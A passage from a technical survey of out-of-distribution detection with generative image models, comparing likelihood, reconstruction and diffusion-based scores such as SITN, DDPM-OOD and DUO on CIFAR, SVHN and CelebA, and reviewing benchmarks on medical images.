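The combined score isn't a calibrated probability. With two independent statistics, about 10% of ID images would score above 0.95, because each image has two chances to do so. Bomatter and colleagues correct this by splitting the held-out ID images in half. They estimate the quantiles from the first half and the distribution of the combined score from the second. To allow 5% false alarms, the detector flags images whose combined score is in the top 5% of that distribution. Unlike Fisher's method, this works even when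 the statistics are correlated.

They prove that with $n$ held-out images, the false-alarm rate is at most

$$\alpha+4\sqrt{\frac1n\log\frac4\delta}+\sqrt{\frac1n\log\frac2\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the intended rate. For their 5,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, $\alpha=5\%$ and $\delta=5\%$, the bound is 19.6%, which is hardly strict control. But the bound is looser than it has to be. Once the first half has fixed the score, only the second half affects the accuracy of the threshold, so the first square root can be dropped, which lowers the limit to about 7.7%. On CIFAR-10 test images, the measured false-alarm rates were close to the intended ones.

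This control holds even when the model is poor, because the threshold comes from real ID images processed by the same model, but a poor model makes the detector miss more OOD images. The guarantee no longer applies if the ID images change after calibration.

### How the methods compare

Bomatter and colleagues ran typicality, DoSE and SITN on the same flow-matching models. For DoSE they used the KDE version and replaced Glow's log-determinant with the corresponding integral. The table gives single-image AUROCs.

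| Pair | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10→CelebA | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN→CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN→CelebA | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA→CIFAR-10 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA→SVHN | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |
| Average | 0.751 | 0.785 | 0.916 |

SITN clearly leads on four pairs and nearly ties with DoSE on the two where SVHN is the ID dataset. Methods that improve detection on CIFAR-10→SVHN usually do worse in the reverse direction, but SITN avoids this trade-off. DoSE did much worse here than in its original tests with Glow (0.973 on CIFAR-10→SVHN and 0.861 on CelebA→CIFAR-10), so its statistics are evidently less informative in some models than in others.

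Most of SITN's advantage comes from its choice of statistics. When Bomatter and colleagues combined SITN's two statistics using DoSE's KDE method, the AUROC on CIFAR-10→SVHN was still 0.915. Taking the larger of the two statistics' quantiles instead raised the AUROC to 0.946 on that pair and from 0.615 to 0.671 on CIFAR-10→CelebA. The KDE method also treats unusually low values as suspicious, but for these statistics only high values indicate a problem.

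On the damaged photographs of CIFAR-10-C, typicality averaged 0.69, DoSE 0.78 and SITN 0.85. The scores varied widely between kinds of damage, as this selection shows.

| Damage | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Pixelation | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Motion blur | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Fog | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
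| Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Reduced contrast | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

DoSE beat SITN on seven of the 19 kinds of damage, including three of the four kinds of added noise. SITN's lowest result was 0.60, while typicality and DoSE each fell below chance on at least one kind. SITN's two statistics complement each other, with the Anderson–Darling statistic more sensitive to brightness changes and the spectral statistic more sensitive to motion blur and pixelation.

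### Overlapping likelihoods and plain backgrounds

Typicality scored below chance on CIFAR-10→CelebA because the faces' likelihoods lie closer to the CIFAR-10 average than those of many CIFAR-10 photographs. If both sets of log-likelihoods were Gaussian with the same average, a standard deviation only about 22% smaller for the faces would produce an AUROC of 0.421. DoSE also failed on this pair, so examining the two terms separately didn't solve the problem here, although it had for Glow trained on CelebA.

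Two-sided tests also raise false alarms on ID images with extreme likelihoods. CIFAR-10 is so varied that its test images have both the highest and the lowest likelihoods when compared with SVHN. The images that the typicality test scores as most abnormal are mostly simple CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds. Most of DoSE's 150 highest-scoring images were also from CIFAR-10, whereas most of SITN's were SVHN house numbers. A detector with a very strict threshold flags only the highest-scoring images, so typicality and DoSE can perform worse in practice than their AUROCs suggest.

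SITN often fails to turn a large uniform background into proper noise. The area remains visible in $z$, and the Anderson–Darling statistic then flags the image, even if it comes from CIFAR-10. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the cause is the U-Net, the convolutional network they used to learn the velocity. House numbers often have plain backgrounds too, so the same defect may account for some of SITN's success on SVHN. Calibration limits the overall rate of false alarms but doesn't spread them evenly across images, so ID images with plain backgrounds are likely to cause a disproportionate share.

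## Reconstruction error and other scores from diffusion models

A diffusion model learns by removing noise from ID images, so one might expect it to restore those images better than unfamiliar ones. Reconstruction methods rely on this expectation. They damage the input, use the model to repair it, and take the distance between the original and the repaired image as the OOD score. The diffusion-based detectors reviewed in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) all worked this way.

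The idea began with autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and rebuild it from that code. If the code is too short, the network rebuilds even ID images poorly, and if it is too long, the network can copy any input. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, measured an AUROC of 0.994 for an autoencoder on SVHN→CIFAR-10 and 0.032 on CIFAR-10→SVHN, the same asymmetry as with likelihood. They observe that autoencoders do well when the OOD images have more complicated textures than the ID images, and fail when the OOD images are simpler and therefore easier to rebuild.

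Changing the size of the code doesn't solve the problem. Enlarging one autoencoder with a memory module raised its AUROC from 0.569 to 0.915 on FashionMNIST→MNIST but lowered it from 0.986 to 0.893 on SVHN→CIFAR-10.

### Restoring an image from many noise levels

In a diffusion model, the amount of added noise does the job of the code length, and the user can vary it without retraining. The noisy version of an image $x_0$ at step $t$ is

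$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 to about 0 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1,000. With little noise, the model has most of the image to work from. With full noise, it has nothing and invents a new image. Graham and colleagues' method, DDPM-OOD, uses the whole range:

1. Add noise to the test image at 100 levels, from $t=10$ to $t=1{,}000$.
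2. Let the model denoise each version back to a clean image.
3. Compare each result with the original by mean squared error and by LPIPS, a distance between the features that a neural network extracts from two images.
4. Convert each of the 200 distances to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above its average on held-out ID images.
5. Average the z-scores.

A model trained on SVHN restored house numbers that still resembled the originals after noise up to about $t=500$ or 600. Its restorations of CIFAR-10 photographs began to look different from the originals after only $t=100$. DDPM-OOD beat DoSE, which checks several likelihood statistics at once, on 13 of 15 dataset pairs. Eight of those 15 used mirrored or upside-down copies of ID images as the OOD data.

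The following AUROCs help separate the effect of using many noise levels from the effect of the distance measure. The single-level results use $t=250$.

| Pair | Squared error, one level | Squared error, 100 levels | LPIPS, 100 levels | Both distances, 100 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | 0.378 | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10→CelebA | 0.602 | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
| CelebA→SVHN | 0.673 | 0.775 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
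| CelebA→CIFAR-10 | 0.802 | 0.863 | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| SVHN→CIFAR-10 | 0.904 | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.990 |
| SVHN→CelebA | 0.942 | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.996 |
| FashionMNIST→MNIST | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.974 |

Using more noise levels helped on every pair, but only slightly on CIFAR-10→SVHN, where the success came from LPIPS. By squared error alone, restored house numbers were still closer to their originals than restored CIFAR-10 photographs were. The LPIPS features come from AlexNet, a classifier trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, so DDPM-OOD uses information about images that the ID data don't supply.

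### Filling in hidden patches

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, hide part of the image instead of adding noise to all of it. Their method, Lift, Map, Detect (LMD), divides the image into an 8×8 grid and masks half of the squares in a checkerboard pattern. The diffusion model then fills the gaps, starting from pure noise. After every denoising step, LMD overwrites the visible squares with the original image at the matching noise level, so that the model generates content that fits its surroundings.

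A model trained on faces should fill in the missing parts of a face correctly, but not those of a fire hydrant. LMD uses LPIPS to measure how far each completed image is from the original. Because completions are partly random, LMD completes each image ten times and takes the median distance. It swaps the masked and visible squares between attempts so that every part of the image gets hidden.

Mask size involves the same compromise as the length of an autoencoder's code. If the mask covers the whole image, the reconstruction doesn't depend on the input, so even ID images from a varied dataset come back looking very different. In a small test at 256×256 pixels, a model trained on faces separated 100 CelebA faces from 100 ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 0.991, using one reconstruction per image.

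### Why reconstruction error can invert

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows that squared error can fail even with a perfect denoiser. Given a noisy image $x_t$, the denoiser with the lowest average squared error returns the probability-weighted average of the clean images that could have produced it. Let $D_p$ be this ideal denoiser for the ID distribution and $D_q$ the one for the OOD distribution.

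When $D_p$ restores an OOD image, its expected error has two parts. One is the error that $D_q$ would make on the same image. The other is the squared distance between the outputs of $D_p$ and $D_q$. There is no cross term, because the errors of $D_q$ average to zero at every $x_t$. Subtracting the error of $D_p$ on ID images gives the average lead of OOD images in reconstruction error:

$$\Delta=(E_q-E_p)+\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\|D_p(x_t)-D_q(x_t)\|^2.$$

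$E_p$ and $E_q$ are the lowest achievable errors on ID and OOD images. The difference $E_q - E_p$ is negative if OOD images are easier to denoise. The last term, the mismatch, can't be negative and grows as the two denoisers disagree more. Detection needs $\Delta$ to be positive. The formula closely resembles the one for likelihood, with denoising difficulty in place of entropy and the mismatch in place of the divergence.

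Reconstruction error is also lower for OOD data than for ID data in the entropy example, where the ID data follow $N(0,I)$ and the OOD data follow $N(0,0.25I)$ in 3,072 dimensions. With added noise of standard deviation 1, the ideal ID denoiser halves its input, and its average squared error on ID data is 1,536. The ideal OOD denoiser would have an average squared error of 614 on OOD data. Using the ID denoiser instead adds 346, for a total of 960, which is still far below 1,536. Javid and colleagues prove that OOD data have the lower error at every noise level whenever the ID and OOD data are Gaussians with the same centre and the OOD data have lower variance in some directions and higher variance in none.

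They also estimated both terms with trained denoisers on CIFAR-10→SVHN and CIFAR-100→SVHN. House numbers were easier to denoise than photographs, and the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage, depending on the pair and the noise level. Squared error alone had an AUROC of 0.148 on CIFAR-10→SVHN and 0.122 on CIFAR-100→SVHN.

### The path from image to noise

Other scores measure how the model processes an image rather than how well it reconstructs it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) introduced DiffPath, which tracks the path from an image to Gaussian noise. The network's output at each step measures how fast the image is changing, and the change in that output between steps measures how sharply the path curves. The simple version, DiffPath-1D, uses only curvature, while DiffPath-6D uses both measures. The same diffusion model works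 for all ID datasets because the method only requires that images from different distributions follow different paths.

However, out-of-distribution inputs do not always get larger values. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) plots both quantities for a model trained on CIFAR-10. SVHN images got lower values than CIFAR-10 images, and the values for CIFAR-100 overlapped heavily with those for CIFAR-10. A detector that flags only large values would therefore treat SVHN as in-distribution, the same error that likelihood-based detectors make.

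### Uncertainty about the clean image

EigenScore, their own method, measures how many different clean images could plausibly lie behind a noisy one. The spread of these candidates is the posterior covariance. For an ideal denoiser $D$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma_t$, it follows from how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input:

$$\operatorname{Cov}[x\mid x_t]=\sigma_t^2\,\nabla D(x_t).$$

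The eigenvalues of this matrix are the variances of the candidates along its principal directions. Computing the whole matrix would take too long, so EigenScore finds only the largest few eigenvalues. It starts with random directions, nudges the noisy image forwards and backwards along each, and denoises both versions. The difference between the two denoised images gives a new direction. EigenScore repeats this several times, keeping the directions perpendicular to each other, and they settle on those along which the denoised image changes most. It then adds up the three largest eigenvalues at each noise level, standardises these sums using ID images, and adds the results.

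Shoushtari and colleagues justify this by arguing that an ID denoiser must, on average, make larger errors on OOD images than on ID images. Their proof compares two denoisers on the same images and shows that the one matched to those images has the smaller error. But a detector applies one denoiser to two sets of images, and the decomposition above allows either set to have the larger error. In their experiments, squared error averaged only 0.652 over 12 pairs, compared with 0.834 for the eigenvalues.

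They also state that every eigenvalue approaches the noise variance under very strong noise, but the posterior covariance actually approaches the ordinary covariance of the ID data, because the noisy image no longer contains information about the original. Javid and colleagues prove this for mixtures of Gaussians. In either case the eigenvalues stop depending on the test image, so the advice to avoid strong noise is sound.

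### Two parallel sheets

Javid and colleagues use a geometric example to show how uncertainty can work where reconstruction fails. The ID data lie on two parallel sheets, and the OOD data lie on the plane halfway between them. When there is enough noise to hide which sheet a point came from, the denoiser averages the two possibilities and moves the point to the middle. This is wrong for every ID point and almost exactly right for every OOD point, so reconstruction error is higher for ID data than for OOD data.

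The uncertainty still appears in the posterior covariance as a large variance in the direction from one sheet to the other. This variance is greatest midway between the sheets, where noisy OOD points fall more often than noisy ID points. The total posterior variance is therefore higher on average for OOD points at every noise level.

Let each sheet lie at distance $m$ from the midpoint between them, and let $u$ be a noisy point's position along the line between the sheets, measured from that midpoint in noise standard deviations. If the sheets are $\zeta$ noise standard deviations apart, the denoiser predicts the position $m\tanh(\zeta u/2)$, with variance $m^2\operatorname{sech}^2(\zeta u/2)$. Averaging over the noise gives these values, in units of $m^2$. The values exclude movement along the sheets, which contributes equally for ID and OOD data.

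| Distance between sheets | ID error | OOD error | ID posterior variance | OOD posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 noise standard deviation | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 4 noise standard deviations | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

With less noise, the denoiser can identify the right sheet, and reconstruction error gives the correct order. Posterior variance gives the correct order in both rows, but the margin is much smaller when the noise is strong.

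The example relies on ID data that form separate groups. For the two Gaussians, the posterior covariance is the same for every input, so a score based on it would do no better than chance.

### How DUO combines two scores

DUO pairs reconstruction error with a measure of sensitivity inside the network. Its reconstruction score is plain squared error at five mild noise levels, without LPIPS. For sensitivity, it takes the features $\phi$ from one intermediate layer and records how they respond when the noisy image moves a small distance $\delta$ in each of 32 random directions $v_j$:

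$$r_j=\frac{\phi(x_t+\delta v_j)-\phi(x_t-\delta v_j)}{2\delta}.$$

If $R$ is the matrix with these 32 responses as rows, the score is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of $RR^\top/32$. A high score means the features react strongly to small changes in the image.

Sensitivity can differ between ID and OOD inputs even when their features have the same distribution. Suppose ID inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with $\phi(x)=x$, and OOD inputs are uniform between 2 and 2.5, with $\phi(x)=2(x-2)$. The feature is uniform between 0 and 1 in both cases, so a detector can't use its value to tell them apart. But the squared slope is 1 for every ID input and 4 for every OOD input.

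Javid and colleagues measure sensitivity at an intermediate layer because later layers can suppress the signal. In trained networks with SVHN as the OOD data, the output was about as sensitive to SVHN as to ID images, or less so, while several intermediate layers were more sensitive to SVHN.

DUO selects all its settings using 500 held-out ID images. To choose the layer, it rotates the images or turns them upside down, uses the altered copies in place of OOD data, and picks the layer whose sensitivity best separates the copies from the originals. The chosen layer separated them with an AUROC of 0.87 for CIFAR-10 and 0.69 for SVHN. DUO then keeps the three of five candidate noise levels at which sensitivity varies least among ID images, relative to its average.

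After standardising both scores on ID data, DUO adds them as $\gamma z_R+(1-\gamma)z_J$, where $z_R$ is the reconstruction score and $z_J$ the sensitivity score. The weight that moves OOD data furthest from the ID average, relative to the spread of ID scores, is usually

$$\gamma=\frac{\Delta_R-\rho\,\Delta_J}{(1-\rho)(\Delta_R+\Delta_J)}.$$

$\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_J$ are the average shifts of the two scores on OOD data, and $\rho$ is their correlation on ID data. DUO again estimates the shifts from the altered copies. For CIFAR-10, the estimated shifts were 0.439 for reconstruction and 2.629 for sensitivity, and the correlation was −0.096, which gives reconstruction a weight of 0.206.

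| Pair | Reconstruction only | Sensitivity only | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100→SVHN | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
| CelebA→SVHN | 0.558 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 |
| SVHN→CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100→CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 |
| Average over 12 pairs | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 |

The combination prevents the worst failures of squared error, but when CIFAR-100 is paired with SVHN or CelebA, one score alone does better. No single weight suits both pairs, because sensitivity works better with SVHN and reconstruction works better with CelebA. The exact weight matters little on average, since weighting the two scores equally on every pair gives 0.887.

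Javid and colleagues also chose the layer and noise levels using real OOD images, which raised the average to 0.920. For the CIFAR and SVHN models, those images came from CelebA. The average rose only because results improved on the three pairs with CelebA as the OOD data. Results on the other nine got slightly worse overall, so tuning on one kind of OOD image did not help with the others.

### The methods compared on 12 pairs

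Javid and colleagues compared DUO with 12 other detectors on every pairing of CelebA, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The table gives AUROCs for eight of the 13. Typicality and DoSE use Glow, and the rest use diffusion models.

| Pair | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | DDPM-OOD | LMD | DiffPath | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA→CIFAR-10 | 0.507 | 0.676 | 0.630 | 0.922 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
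| CelebA→CIFAR-100 | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.615 | 0.928 | 0.848 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| CelebA→SVHN | 0.753 | 0.773 | 0.808 | 0.992 | 0.950 | 0.964 | 0.888 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 | 0.558 | 0.558 | 0.504 | 0.618 | 0.601 | 0.554 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | 0.545 | 0.714 | 0.752 | 0.944 | 0.821 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10→CelebA | 0.599 | 0.469 | 0.456 | 0.642 | 0.834 | 0.885 | 0.873 | 0.872 |
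| CIFAR-100→CIFAR-10 | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.491 | 0.462 | 0.569 | 0.475 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100→CelebA | 0.484 | 0.464 | 0.520 | 0.496 | 0.595 | 0.887 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| CIFAR-100→SVHN | 0.481 | 0.648 | 0.777 | 0.870 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.661 | 0.839 |
| SVHN→CIFAR-10 | 0.635 | 0.957 | 0.911 | 0.963 | 0.780 | 0.919 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| SVHN→CIFAR-100 | 0.660 | 0.961 | 0.904 | 0.972 | 0.749 | 0.941 | 0.982 | 0.994 |
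| SVHN→CelebA | 0.636 | 0.994 | 0.956 | 0.996 | 0.872 | 0.328 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.584 | 0.701 | 0.693 | 0.817 | 0.771 | 0.784 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

Of the detectors left out, the best was DiffPathV2, a later version of DiffPath, with an average of 0.810.

DUO has the best average, but DUO's developers ran the comparison. About two thirds of its lead over EigenScore comes from the three pairs with SVHN as the OOD data. On those pairs, DDPM-OOD does nearly as well as DUO (0.935 on average against 0.942), and it does better on CIFAR-100→SVHN.

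CIFAR-100 is the hardest ID dataset. No method exceeds 0.657 on CIFAR-100→CIFAR-10, and both EigenScore and DUO are near or below chance on CIFAR-100→CelebA, where DiffPath reaches 0.887. DiffPath drops to 0.328 on SVHN→CelebA, possibly because its single diffusion model was trained on CelebA, the OOD dataset in this pair.

Each pair used only 500 ID and 500 OOD test images. At an AUROC near 0.88, that gives a standard error of about 0.01, so the 0.004 difference between EigenScore and DUO on CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 is within sampling error. Across five random seeds, DUO's average on the three CIFAR-100 pairs had a standard deviation of 0.017.

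EigenScore's average was 0.869 in the original paper, where Shoushtari and colleagues chose the noise levels for each pair using 500 OOD images. On CIFAR-100→CelebA, this tuning gave 0.700, compared with 0.448 for a fixed set of levels. The 0.838 in the table is the fairer figure for a detector that has seen no OOD data. Shoushtari is an author of both papers, and eight of the other methods have exactly the same results in both, so the second comparison is not an independent check of the first.

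The likelihood column needs the most caution. Other studies found severe inversion on CIFAR-10→SVHN and near-perfect detection on SVHN→CIFAR-10. Bomatter and colleagues, for example, measured 0.105 and 0.980 with flow matching, but this table has 0.545 and 0.635. Subtracting the PNG file size changed none of the 12 results here by more than 0.020, but in Bomatter and colleagues' tests it raised CIFAR-10→SVHN to 0.782. The two groups used different models and likelihood calculations, but differences this large suggest that 0.584 is a poor guide to diffusion likelihood in general.

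The comparison also leaves out Signal in the Noise, which averaged 0.916 on six of these pairs in its own tests. DUO averages 0.975 on the same six, but the two results come from different models and test images.

Javid and colleagues also tested larger images. With ImageNet at 64×64 pixels as the ID data, DDPM-OOD scored only 0.208 on SVHN, so LPIPS does not always prevent the inversion. On the same test, LMD scored 0.901 and DUO 0.952. On photographs of textures, DUO scored 0.813, below DiffPathV2 at 0.860. With a model of human faces at 256×256 pixels, DUO separated human faces from animal faces almost perfectly (0.999), while LMD did no better than chance (0.485).

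### Computing cost

Javid and colleagues timed six of the detectors on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, scoring one image at a time.

| Method | Network evaluations per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 |

GEPC checks whether the model's response stays consistent when the image is transformed, and it averaged 0.784 over the 12 pairs. At these speeds, DUO would take about 47 minutes to score the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images one by one, and LMD would take about 22 days.

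Running time also depends on how many evaluations can run in parallel. DUO needs 64 evaluations for sensitivity at each of three noise levels and five for reconstruction, all of which can run in parallel. DiffPath needs only ten, but they must run in order, so it takes about as long as DUO. Memory limits how many evaluations can run in parallel on large images, and at 256×256 pixels Javid and colleagues reduced the number of random directions from 32 to eight.

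The time for DDPM-OOD must come from a reduced version, since the full method needs 5,050 evaluations with a fast sampler and 50,500 without one. Graham and colleagues found that cutting the number of noise levels from 100 to 25 reduced the evaluations to 1,225 and lowered the AUROC by only 0.006 on average. With 13 levels the drop was 0.015, and with fewer the results were much worse. They consider a delay of minutes acceptable for some medical images, but not for a self-driving car.

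## Results on medical images

A system that reads chest X-rays may receive an X-ray of a knee, a chest X-ray taken from the wrong side, or a good chest X-ray showing a disease that was missing from its training data. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, divide medical OOD inputs along these lines:

- **Unrelated images** show something the system was never meant to assess, such as a photograph or another part of the body.
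- **Wrongly prepared images** show the right part of the body but are blurred, badly exposed, taken from the wrong angle or processed differently from the training images.
- **Unseen conditions** are correctly taken images of a disease or other finding that the training data did not include.

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) lists seven sources of such differences. A change of imaging technique or body area usually makes an image unrelated. A change of view, image quality or acquisition protocol makes it wrongly prepared, and a new class of target is an unseen condition. The seventh source, a different group of patients, is harder to classify. Cao and colleagues count children's chest X-rays as wrongly prepared, although the X-rays were taken correctly.

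### The 2020 benchmark

Cao and colleagues ran four evaluations, each with its own ID data.

| ID images | Unrelated | Wrongly prepared | Unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal chest X-rays | Photographs, symbols, noise, X-rays of bones | Other views, children | Enlarged heart, nodule, mass, collapsed lung |
| Lateral (side-view) chest X-rays | As above | Other views, children | The same four |
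| Retinal photographs | Photographs, symbols, noise | Poor-quality retinal images | Glaucoma |
| Slides of lymph-node tissue | Photographs, symbols, noise, blood cells | Other tissues and stains | None available |

The generative detectors used reconstruction error, not likelihood. They included ordinary autoencoders, VAEs, and an encoder and decoder trained adversarially, as in a GAN. The adversarial version did not clearly improve on the ordinary autoencoders for frontal X-rays, so Cao and colleagues left it out of the other three evaluations.

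The competing methods used a classifier trained on the ID images. Some relied on its confidence and others on its features. The feature-based methods included the Mahalanobis score, which fits a Gaussian to each class, and a binary classifier trained to separate ID from OOD features.

Many methods detected unrelated and wrongly prepared images in the X-ray and retinal evaluations. On the unseen chest conditions, no method was significantly more accurate than chance across the repeated trials. The autoencoders worked on images reduced to 64×64 pixels, where a one-centimetre nodule in a 40-centimetre-wide X-ray is less than two pixels across. Low resolution can't be the whole explanation, though, because an enlarged heart is still visible at that size and the classifier-based methods failed too.

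The binary classifier had the best average accuracy, and Cao and colleagues recommend it as the default. However, it learned from labelled OOD images. To detect unrelated inputs, for example, they trained it on three randomly chosen OOD datasets and tested it on the rest. The reconstruction methods used the OOD training images only to set a threshold.

Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2023), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, measured how much the choice of OOD training images matters. They trained a chest X-ray classifier to mark every label as absent, including "no finding", for OOD images. With other X-rays and ordinary photographs as the OOD training images, it separated chest X-rays from three collections of other body parts with an average AUROC of 0.999. With a few thousand photographs alone, the average was 0.913. The Mahalanobis score reached 0.982 without any OOD training images.

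Unseen conditions can sometimes be detected. Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained classifiers to distinguish two chest conditions and tested them on images of other conditions. The best method was ODIN, which changes each pixel slightly in the direction that makes the classifier more confident, then uses the resulting confidence as the score.

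| ID conditions | Unseen conditions | Plain confidence | Mahalanobis | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, collapsed lung | Fracture | 0.678 | 0.580 | 0.841 |
| Lung opacity, fluid around the lung | Fracture, pneumonia | 0.458 | 0.526 | 0.862 |

The Mahalanobis score had been the best single-model method on CIFAR-10→SVHN, at 0.984, but that success did not carry over to chest X-rays. Cao and colleagues had also tested ODIN, which failed to detect unseen chest conditions. The two studies used different classifiers and conditions, and Berger and colleagues excluded X-rays that showed both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, which may have made their test easier.

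### A perfect score on brain scans

In *Generative AI for Medical Imaging* (Pinaya, Graham and colleagues, 2023), a detector using raw likelihood reached a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on all eight OOD datasets. It was trained on three-dimensional MRI scans of brains with tumours. A vector-quantised VAE first compresses each scan into a grid of codes from a fixed list. A transformer then computes the likelihood of the codes autoregressively, as PixelCNN does with pixels.

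Six of the eight were CT scans of the liver, lungs, pancreas, spleen, colon and liver vessels. CT measures a different physical property from MRI, and the organs have different shapes, so the detector didn't need to pick up subtle differences. The other two were MRI scans of the prostate and of the hippocampus, a small structure inside the brain. The hippocampus scans are tight crops, so resizing them to match the whole-brain scans makes the hippocampus fill the image.

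Using brain scans as the ID images may also have helped. They have the skull removed and a black background, which may make them simpler than abdominal scans, and likelihood usually works when the ID images are simpler than the OOD images. Training on abdominal CT and testing on brain scans would show whether the result holds in the other direction.

Detectors without a generative model can do as well on a similar task. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 scores using a classifier trained on brain MRI and scans of the heart and abdomen, also from MRI. Five scores, including the nearest-neighbour score KNN, had an AUROC of 1.000. Plain classifier confidence reached only 0.785.

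### Altered scans and latent diffusion

The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge (MOOD) is a public competition with harder test cases. According to Gutbrod and colleagues, the ID data are MRI scans of healthy adults and CT scans of patients over 50 referred for colonoscopy. The OOD scans contain artificial corruptions and alterations, or real conditions missing from the ID data. Many therefore show the same body part as the training scans, so methods can't rely on the most obvious clue, a different body part. Results varied widely between types of anomaly, and no method was reliable enough for immediate clinical use.

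The size of three-dimensional scans is a practical problem for diffusion detectors. A brain scan of 160×224×160 voxels has about 5.7 million values, nearly 1,900 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Latent diffusion reduces the computation by compressing the scan with an autoencoder and running the diffusion model on the compressed version. Pinaya and colleagues trained such a model on 41,162 brain scans, compressing each to about 34,000 values.

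They used this model to generate scans and tested only the transformer as an OOD detector, but their timings give a rough idea of how long detection with the diffusion model would take. Generating one scan in 200 steps took about 22 seconds, or 0.11 seconds per step. At that speed, DDPM-OOD would take about two minutes per scan with 25 noise levels and about nine minutes with all 100. Compression also reduces accuracy, because the diffusion model can't detect a small lesion that the autoencoder has already removed.

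### Flagging an image and locating a lesion

Hong and colleagues distinguish OOD detection from finding disease with a model trained only on healthy images. An OOD detector protects another system, such as a tumour classifier, for which tumours are familiar inputs. For a model of healthy brains, every tumour is an anomaly, and finding it is the main task. Researchers often test the same generative models on both tasks.

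A model may flag a whole image or mark the abnormal pixels. Reconstruction error works for both, because each pixel has its own error and the average gives a score for the image. But averaging can hide a small lesion. If a lesion covers 1% of an image and the error there is ten times the normal level, the image's average rises by only 9%.

*MedIAnomaly* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why reconstruction error is an unreliable sign of a lesion. A model trained on healthy images may reproduce the lesion too, leaving little error to detect. The model also makes errors on healthy tissue, especially around edges, and these can be larger than the error at a lesion, even when the model replaces the lesion with perfect healthy tissue.

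Suppose healthy tissue has brightness 0.5 and a lesion has brightness 0.6. If the model perfectly replaces the lesion with healthy tissue, the squared error is 0.01 per pixel. If it misplaces a healthy edge between tissues of brightness 0.5 and 0.8 by one pixel, the squared error there is 0.09, nine times as large. Squared error therefore works best for lesions that are much brighter or darker than their surroundings, which a simple brightness threshold could often find too.

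For this reason, Cai and colleagues included pixel brightness as a baseline when they tested 30 anomaly-detection methods on seven datasets. All the methods learned from healthy or otherwise normal images. The table gives AUROCs for flagging whole images. AnoDDPM and AutoDDPM reconstruct images with diffusion models, and AutoDDPM also masks suspicious areas and restores them. The perceptual autoencoder compares images by the features of an ImageNet classifier. The last column gives results for a Gaussian fitted to such features, without reconstruction.

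| Dataset | Brightness | Autoencoder | AnoDDPM, Gaussian noise | AutoDDPM | Perceptual autoencoder | ImageNet features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA, chest X-ray | 0.458 | 0.675 | 0.523 | 0.836 | 0.875 | 0.870 |
| VinDr-CXR, chest X-ray | 0.463 | 0.564 | 0.412 | 0.694 | 0.753 | 0.674 |
| Brain Tumor, MRI | 0.804 | 0.859 | 0.399 | 0.927 | 0.957 | 0.972 |
| BraTS2021, brain MRI | 0.668 | 0.826 | 0.688 | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.728 |
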